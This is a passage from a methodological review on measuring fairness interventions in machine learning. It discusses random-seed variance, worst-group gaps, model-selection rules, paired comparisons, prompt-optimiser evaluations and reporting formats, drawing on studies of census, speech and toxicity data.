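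Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, found that models trained on electronic health records with different random seeds could perform almost equally well overall but differ substantially in their results for patient subgroups. They found no evidence that better overall performance came at the subgroups' expense.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models to detect toxic comments. They compared texts that mention religion with texts that do not, and recorded the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. For one model, DeBERTa-large, this difference ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across random seeds, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Someone who trained the model once could have concluded, depending on the seed,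 that it was among the fairest of the 14 or among the least fair.

In a separate experiment on the amount of training data, Baldini and colleagues averaged eleven runs and left out the few in which training had failed. Leaving them out is reasonable if a developer would notice and discard such models, but the average then describes only the runs a developer would keep. The error bars show one standard error, which for eleven runs is less than a third of the standard deviation. A reader who mistook the bars for the spread between models would greatly underestimate that spread.

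Ganesh, Chang and colleagues looked for the cause in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). They trained small neural networks on US census data, mainly to predict income, and used the same data split throughout. They measured fairness by the average of the absolute differences between women and men in true and false positive rates. They varied only the starting weights in one set of 50 runs, and only the order of the training examples in another.

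The runs' fairness scores rose and fell together from epoch to epoch when the runs used the same data order (average correlation 0.94), but not when they shared only their starting weights (0.04). The order of the data was therefore the main source of variation, and the most recent examples mattered most. Predictions changed most often for high-earning women, the smallest of the four combinations of gender and income. Their share of changing predictions was almost twice that of any other combination.

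This helps explain why the minimum gap can be so unstable under equal opportunity, where a small group of high earners often determines it. The variation also persisted when Ganesh and colleagues used fairness methods, including FairBatch. So the reversals inferred above for FairBatch on Adult may reflect real differences between models as well as test-set noise.

Ganesh and colleagues also propose a way to measure the variation with less computation. Fairness scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had nearly the same distribution as final scores from 200 separate runs, so a researcher could test saved versions of one model instead of training many. This method covers only variation from training, since every version is tested on the same data. They demonstrated it on small networks that had already reached stable accuracy.

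#### Seeds against a design choice

The most detailed recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared the effect of the seed with the effect of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, in which one network processes the audio, a projector compresses it into a shorter sequence, and a language model writes the transcript. They tested five compression settings, which turned ten seconds of speech into between 63 and 168 units.

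They ran the standard setting with six seeds, two other settings with three of those seeds each, and the remaining two settings once each, for a total of 14 runs on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Their main measure is the normalised gap, which is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. For speech, the error rate is the word error rate, which is the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words spoken. In the four-group example, the normalised gap would be 0.16/0.166, or 0.96. It summarises each run but does not identify which groups have the highest and lowest error rates.

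Ginjala and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in this measure came from the compression setting and how much came from the seed, using the nine runs that paired each of three settings with each of three seeds. The remainder in each row is variation that neither explains alone.

| Groups compared by | Due to compression | Due to seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 8.3% | 85.3% |
| Accent | 1.1% | 91.0% |
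| Gender | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| Age | 90.8% | 4.9% |

Ethnicity was the main comparison, and the seed's effect on it is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). But 85.3 per cent is not a typical figure, because Ginjala and colleagues had decided in advance to keep ethnicity as the main comparison only if the seed's effect was clearly larger than compression's, and that rule favours a large number. For gender and age, compression mattered far more than the seed.

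Black speakers were the worst-served group at every compression setting, but at the standard setting their word error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points over the six seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. This case is closer to method 1 than to method 2, because the error rate varied widely with the seed but the worst-served group was the same at every compression setting. If Black speakers were also worst served with every seed, the two orders of averaging would give the same minimum gap.

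A larger test set would not have removed this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation over seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219.

Ordinary validation would not have detected it either. On held-out audiobooks similar to the training data, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the best audiobook result did worst. For accent, most of the seed's effect on the ratio reflected these differences in overall accuracy. For ethnicity, 81 per cent of the variation in the normalised gap remained after adjusting for overall accuracy.

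The seed's effect was weaker with more varied data. Ginjala and colleagues compared it with the effect of compression on 30 combinations of group type and fairness measure. The seed had the larger standard deviation in 23 of them with 460 hours of training data, but in only 6 with 960 hours. For the normalised gap by ethnicity, the seed's standard deviation fell from 2.82 times that of compression to 1.08 times. The amount of data may not be the reason, because the additional recordings were also more difficult, and going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had made the seed's effect larger.

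#### A budget of seeds

Ginjala and colleagues used these spreads to make a guide for comparing two systems. The "ratio" in the table is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. All figures are for 460 hours of training data.

| Measure | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference needed between two single runs | Seeds per system to detect a true difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
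| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

The third column is 2.77 standard deviations, because the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, and 1.96 × √2 is 2.77. On the scale of the four-group example, a normalised gap of 0.30 would be a raw difference of five percentage points. The last column assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and matches the usual formula, in which the number of seeds is about 15.7 times the squared standard deviation divided by the squared difference.

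Because the spreads come from only six runs, Ginjala and colleagues consider the budget accurate only to an order of magnitude. The budget also doesn't transfer to other settings. With 960 hours of training data, one seed would be enough for the comparison that needs five in the second row. Researchers therefore have to estimate the spread for each new model and dataset, and a few pilot runs will give them only a rough idea of how many more they need.

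### A stable correction can help the wrong group

A result that hardly changes over many seeds is reproducible, but the intervention may still be helping the wrong group. One example is Bias Mitigation, a method tested in the college study by McConvey and colleagues, which trains an additional model to decide which predictions to correct. That training involves chance, so they repeated the procedure with 20 seeds.

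When the correction was applied to domestic and international students, each of the 20 runs changed 706 of the 42,138 test predictions, all of them for international students. Every run widened international students' lead in predicted success from 16 to 20 percentage points, so a table of averages would show a standard deviation of zero.

The method was so consistent because it chose which group to help by size, which does not depend on the seed. The 20 runs also shared one split and one underlying model, so they tested only a narrow source of variation. But even with new splits, international students would almost certainly have remained the smaller group, so the method would have made the same choice.

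To find the error, an analyst has to compare the group a method favours with the group that was behind before the correction. When McConvey and colleagues set Bias Mitigation to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success, it changed no predictions, because its other rules also relied on the disadvantaged group being a minority. They caution that a low rate of predicted success does not establish which students are disadvantaged either, and that a college should decide this with its students and staff.

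## Comparing fairness interventions with these numbers

Two interventions can rank differently depending on which gap is compared. Maheshwari and Perrot trained neural networks on the four-group version of Adult with Reduction and with Weighted ERM, a simple baseline that gives examples from smaller groups more weight. Under equal opportunity, Weighted ERM has the smaller mean absolute gap (0.0245 against 0.0259) but the wider minimum gap (−0.1016 against −0.0968). Neither difference is informative, because if the two methods' runs were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 0.010 and 0.056, at least seven times the differences.

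Accuracy parity gives a clearer reversal. In the table, the last column is the sum of the overall accuracy and the minimum gap.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Mean absolute gap | Minimum gap | Worst-off group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGrad | 0.7991 | 0.0130 | −0.0125 | 0.7866 |
| Reduction | 0.7025 | 0.0388 | −0.0525 | 0.6500 |
| Adversarial | 0.8358 | 0.0527 | −0.0401 | 0.7957 |
| Unconstrained | 0.8427 | 0.0546 | −0.0421 | 0.8006 |
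| Weighted ERM | 0.8408 | 0.0575 | −0.0443 | 0.7965 |

Reduction ranks second by mean absolute gap but last by minimum gap. Its mean absolute gap is about five standard errors better than the unconstrained network's, while its minimum gap is about two standard errors worse. The unconstrained network ranks first by the worst-off group's accuracy, and FairGrad, which ranks first by both gaps, is fourth. Reduction improved the mean absolute gap despite severe levelling down. Its average maximum gap is +0.0540, so even its best-served group had an average accuracy of only 0.7565, lower than that of the unconstrained network's worst-off group.

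Some researchers now report a gap and a worst-group result together. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a comparison of fairness methods for image and vision-language models, reports both an accuracy-parity gap and the worst group's performance. *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024) notes that the worst case alone cannot distinguish between two systems whose worst cases are equal.

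### Model selection favours one column

A published row also depends on how the researchers chose the model behind it. Maheshwari and Perrot chose the model with the fairest validation result among those within three points of the best accuracy. This is a form of constrained selection, the term used in *fairlib* (2022), a software framework for comparing fairness methods. The next table shows three hypothetical candidates from one method, all within three points of the best accuracy. Each serves four groups of equal size.

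| Candidate | Overall accuracy | Signed gaps | Mean absolute gap | Minimum gap | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.83 | +0.02, +0.02, +0.02, −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.77 |
| Q | 0.82 | +0.04, +0.04, −0.04, −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| R | 0.85 | +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

A researcher who selects by mean absolute gap publishes P, one who selects by minimum gap publishes Q, and one who selects by lowest group accuracy publishes R. If the first researcher's table also reports the minimum gap, it will show −0.06, even though the method produced a model with −0.04.

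The selection rule probably affects even the baseline in the FairGrad tables. Unconstrained training doesn't use the fairness notion, yet the unconstrained network's accuracy on four-group Adult is 0.8427 in the accuracy-parity row, 0.8347 for equalized odds and 0.8373 for equal opportunity. The seeds were the same, so the rule probably selected different candidates for each notion.

The methods also had different numbers of candidates. FairGrad had 30 per seed, while the baseline BiFair had 360 and Adversarial had 450, because Maheshwari and Perrot tried many more combinations of settings for those two. A lucky validation score does not carry over to the test set, but a longer search is still more likely to find a fairer model, so FairGrad's lead over Adversarial is more impressive. The 2026 benchmark of image and vision-language models tuned every method on every dataset, and the whole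 project took more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors.

Researchers can avoid picking one model by plotting accuracy against fairness for every strength of the intervention, which *fairlib* supports. But they still have to choose a fairness measure to plot, and the choice can matter a great deal. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) evaluated each of its models in 28 ways. For 5.8 per cent of the models, the equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1 depending only on the evaluation. The study calls exploiting this freedom "fairness hacking". The best protection is to fix the groups, the main summary and the selection rule before looking at any test results.

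### Comparing methods run by run

When two methods use the same splits, a test set with unusually hard cases in one group tends to widen that group's gap under both. Subtracting one method's result from the other's within each run removes this shared error. If X and Y are the two results in a run, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The last term is zero for independent runs. The higher the correlation, the more precise the comparison.

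Every method on Adult should have been run on the same five splits, but Maheshwari and Perrot publish only each method's average and standard deviation, which are not enough to calculate the correlation between two methods' results. The table shows how that correlation would affect the 95 per cent interval for FairGrad's 0.0856 improvement in the minimum gap (neural networks, four-group Adult, equal opportunity). It uses the published standard deviations of 0.0643 and 0.0543 and a t-distribution for five paired runs.

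| Assumed correlation | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.046 | −0.042 to +0.213 |
| 0 | 0.038 | −0.019 to +0.190 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | +0.011 to +0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | +0.051 to +0.121 |

The same five runs could thus be inconclusive or fairly strong evidence, depending on a number that the paper leaves out.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives an example from a simulated economy. Adding a universal basic income lowered wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.039 on average over 22 seeds. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero. Sharma warns that pairing makes a comparison less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated.

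The speech-recognition runs of Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the benefit of pairing varies between group types. For ethnicity, the seed explained 85.3 per cent of the variation in the gap, and seed and compression together left only 6.4 per cent unexplained, so a seed that widened the gap at one compression setting tended to widen it at the others. Dividing these percentages by their degrees of freedom, two and four, gives 42.65 and 1.6, and a correlation between settings of (42.65 − 1.6)/(42.65 + 2 × 1.6), or about 0.9. The same calculation gives only 0.3 for age. Both figures are rough because they come from three seeds. Ginjala and colleagues' seed budget assumes independent runs, so a paired comparison by ethnicity could need far fewer seeds.

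Pairing runs by seed does not make a comparison reliable when there are very few runs. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained a text classifier with and without a modification on the same three seeds. The modification raised accuracy by 1.03 percentage points on average, and an ordinary unpaired test gave p = 0.003. Du prefers a sign-flip test, which calculates how often the average difference would be at least this large if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. That test gave p = 0.24.

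With three seeds, the differences have only eight patterns of signs, and the two patterns in which all the signs agree are always at least as extreme as the observed result. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/8, or 0.25, apart from small errors if the test samples the patterns at random. Du expects the test to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with five the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs at least six seeds, so FairGrad's five runs could not reach significance even if FairGrad had done better in all five.

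The shared splits should also differ from run to run. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) used simulated data to compare 20 training runs on one fixed split with 20 runs that each had a new split. New splits made the average score 1.7 to 2.0 times less variable.

### What a gain in the minimum measures

As with Reduction on Adult, the minimum gap may belong to a different group after an intervention. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this problem for prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. Prompt optimisers are programs that rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the version that does best on labelled examples. Marchenko and Somov compared prompts by the worst group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two labels, not by gaps from an overall rate.

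Let b_k be group k's rate before the change and m_k its rate afterwards, and let w be the group with the lowest rate before. The gain in the minimum, min m_k − min b_k, can never exceed group w's own gain, m_w − b_w.

1. The lowest rate before is w's, so minₖ bₖ = b_w.
2. The lowest rate afterwards is no higher than w's, so minₖ mₖ ≤ m_w.
3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives minₖ mₖ − minₖ bₖ ≤ m_w − b_w.

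The two gains are equal only if w still has the lowest rate, alone or tied. The proof works for any list of numbers, so it also applies to signed gaps.

One of their three tasks was to detect toxic comments in six languages with the model Gemma 3 12B. Amharic had the lowest balanced accuracy under the starting prompt. The table shows two prompts from GEPA, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to the model's errors.

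| Prompt | Amharic | German | Gain for Amharic | Gain in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.721 | 0.777 | – | – |
| First GEPA prompt | 0.782 | 0.745 | +0.061 | +0.024 |
| Second GEPA prompt | 0.776 | 0.755 | +0.055 | +0.034 |

With either GEPA prompt, German became the worst-off language. The gain for Amharic is statistically significant with both prompts, but the gain in the minimum is not. The first prompt produced the larger gain for Amharic, while the second produced the larger gain in the minimum.

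The first prompt raised the share of toxic Amharic comments that the model caught from 60 to 85 per cent, and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged from 16 to 29 per cent. A one-line instruction to be stricter led to about as many false alarms (30 per cent) but caught only 76 per cent of the toxic comments, so the first prompt did more than make the model flag more comments.

#### The best of 36 prompts

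The minimum can also exaggerate a gain. On CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the identity they mention, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. To estimate the gain chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test set 4,000 times and recomputed every prompt's gain each time. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its recomputed gains, which simulates prompts with no real effect, and recorded the highest of the 36 results in each sample. These highest results averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's observed gain.

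The result was different on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and the groups are ten genres of text. The best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 by chance, partly because the same genre was worst off under every prompt. On CivilComments, the typical prompt's worst-off group stayed the same in only 47 per cent of the new samples, which makes the minimum noisier. Every group in a test set had nearly the same number of examples, so small groups don't explain the noise.

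Highlighting the best of several fairness interventions in a table is the same kind of selection, so the winner should also be compared with what chance alone would produce.

#### More groups, fewer findings

To isolate the effect of the number of groups, Marchenko and Somov kept the MultiNLI predictions and divided the examples into groups at random. Of 22 optimised prompts, 17 had a significant gain when all the examples were in a single group, but none did with ten random groups. The gains were the same size on average, but the intervals widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups. A study with many groups can therefore miss a real improvement that one with few groups would detect.

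The worst-group gain also depended on the rule for choosing a prompt. Marchenko and Somov simulated 72 rules on MultiNLI. Rules without a penalty for prompts longer than 300 words chose a prompt with a significant worst-group gain in 75 per cent of simulations on average, while rules with the penalty never did. The best prompt had 554 words, so the penalty applied to it.

Four prompts significantly helped the initially worst-off group, two on MultiNLI and two on multilingual toxicity. None of these gains held on two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and three of the eight retests showed significant losses.

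#### Seven checks

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks, the first six of which need only existing predictions:

1. Compare the prompts on the whole test set, without groups.
2. Repeat the worst-group comparison with random groups.
3. Report the number of prompts and the gain that chance would give the best of them.
4. Report how often the worst-off group stays the same when the test set is resampled.
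5. Report the number of groups and the width of the intervals.
6. Report the gain of the initially worst-off group next to the gain in the minimum.
7. Repeat the comparison on a second model.

The last check cost Marchenko and Somov less than $2.50 per benchmark. All seven checks would also suit fairness interventions, although retraining a classifier usually costs more than rerunning a prompt. The proof is general, but the effect sizes were measured on three two-label tasks with balanced test sets. The effect sizes are also hard to predict. Of 18 preregistered predictions, five held, four held in part and nine failed.

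### A reporting format

A report on a fairness intervention should show what happened to each group, whether it happened in every run, and how certain the comparison is. The checklist by Han and colleagues covers the choice of measure but not these points. The two tables below show them for a hypothetical intervention tested in five runs, each with a new split. Both methods use the same splits. Each entry gives a group's accuracy, then its signed gap.

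| Method | Group (people) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Runs as worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A (600) | 0.88, +0.026 | 0.87, +0.015 | 0.88, +0.033 | 0.89, +0.028 | 0.88, +0.028 | 0 |
| Baseline | B (300) | 0.84, −0.014 | 0.85, −0.005 | 0.83, −0.017 | 0.84, −0.022 | 0.84, −0.012 | 0 |
| Baseline | C (100) | 0.74, −0.114 | 0.78, −0.075 | 0.70, −0.147 | 0.76, −0.102 | 0.72, −0.132 | 5 |
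| Intervention | A (600) | 0.87, +0.022 | 0.86, +0.014 | 0.87, +0.028 | 0.87, +0.019 | 0.87, +0.022 | 0 |
| Intervention | B (300) | 0.82, −0.028 | 0.82, −0.026 | 0.81, −0.032 | 0.82, −0.031 | 0.83, −0.018 | 2 |
| Intervention | C (100) | 0.80, −0.048 | 0.84, −0.006 | 0.77, −0.072 | 0.83, −0.021 | 0.77, −0.078 | 3 |

The second table summarises each run first and then averages over the runs. The last column is the average difference within runs, with a 95 per cent interval.

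| Quantity | Baseline | Intervention | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | 0.051 | 0.031 | −0.020 (−0.026 to −0.015) |
| Maximum gap | +0.026 | +0.021 | −0.005 (−0.009 to −0.001) |
| Minimum gap | −0.114 | −0.051 | +0.063 (+0.049 to +0.077) |
| A's accuracy | 0.880 | 0.868 | −0.012 (−0.018 to −0.006) |
| B's accuracy | 0.840 | 0.820 | −0.020 (−0.029 to −0.011) |
| C's accuracy | 0.740 | 0.802 | +0.062 (+0.052 to +0.072) |

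The intervention did help group C. Its gap narrowed by 0.069, slightly more than the minimum did, because B became the worst-off group in two runs. Per 1,000 people, the intervention made about 6 more correct predictions for C but 13 fewer for A and B. Averaging each group's gap before summarising would change the intervention's minimum to −0.045 and leave the other gap summaries unchanged.

Without pairing, the interval for C's accuracy would be +0.015 to +0.109, more than four times as wide. Even the paired intervals are somewhat too narrow because the five splits reuse many of the same people. A table with many intervals will also contain some that exclude zero by chance, which is another reason to name the main comparison in advance.

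The table should include group sizes because a very small group can determine whether an intervention appears to work. When Narla tested Fairlearn's threshold adjustment, it failed to reduce the disparity in five of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a large one. All five results reversed after he either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data.

### The costs of fuller reporting

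Detailed results can reveal private information about people in small groups. Suppose a group has two members whose true label is the desirable one, and the table lists the group's true positive rate as zero. Anyone who can identify those two people learns their true label and that the model rejected both.

Leaving out the group's row may not protect its members, because the groups' results add up to the overall result. In the baseline's first run, the classifier is right about 854 people, including 528 in A and 252 in B, so a reader who knows the group sizes can work out that it is right about 74 people in C. To prevent this, the publisher would have to withhold a second group's result or publish less precise figures, either of which could hide the worst-off group. A reasonable compromise is to report that a small group exists and why its result is missing, and to give the full figures to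 an auditor who must keep them confidential.

Reporting all the gaps also takes more space. Maheshwari and Perrot's table for neural networks on four-group Adult has 20 rows and 60 average gaps. Listing every informative gap in every run would take 540 entries, and an analysis with hundreds of groups would be unreadable in print.

The details can go in a data file instead. With two labels, readers can calculate every gap under all four fairness notions from four counts per group, run and method: the correct and incorrect predictions for people with the desirable label, and the same for everyone else. For that table, the file would hold 4 × 5 × 20 × 4, or 1,600, whole numbers. The printed report then needs the two short tables only for the main comparison. Resampling people with both models' predictions attached also requires the individual predictions, which Marchenko and Somov published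 for their public datasets. For medical or employment records, the counts may be the most that researchers can safely release.
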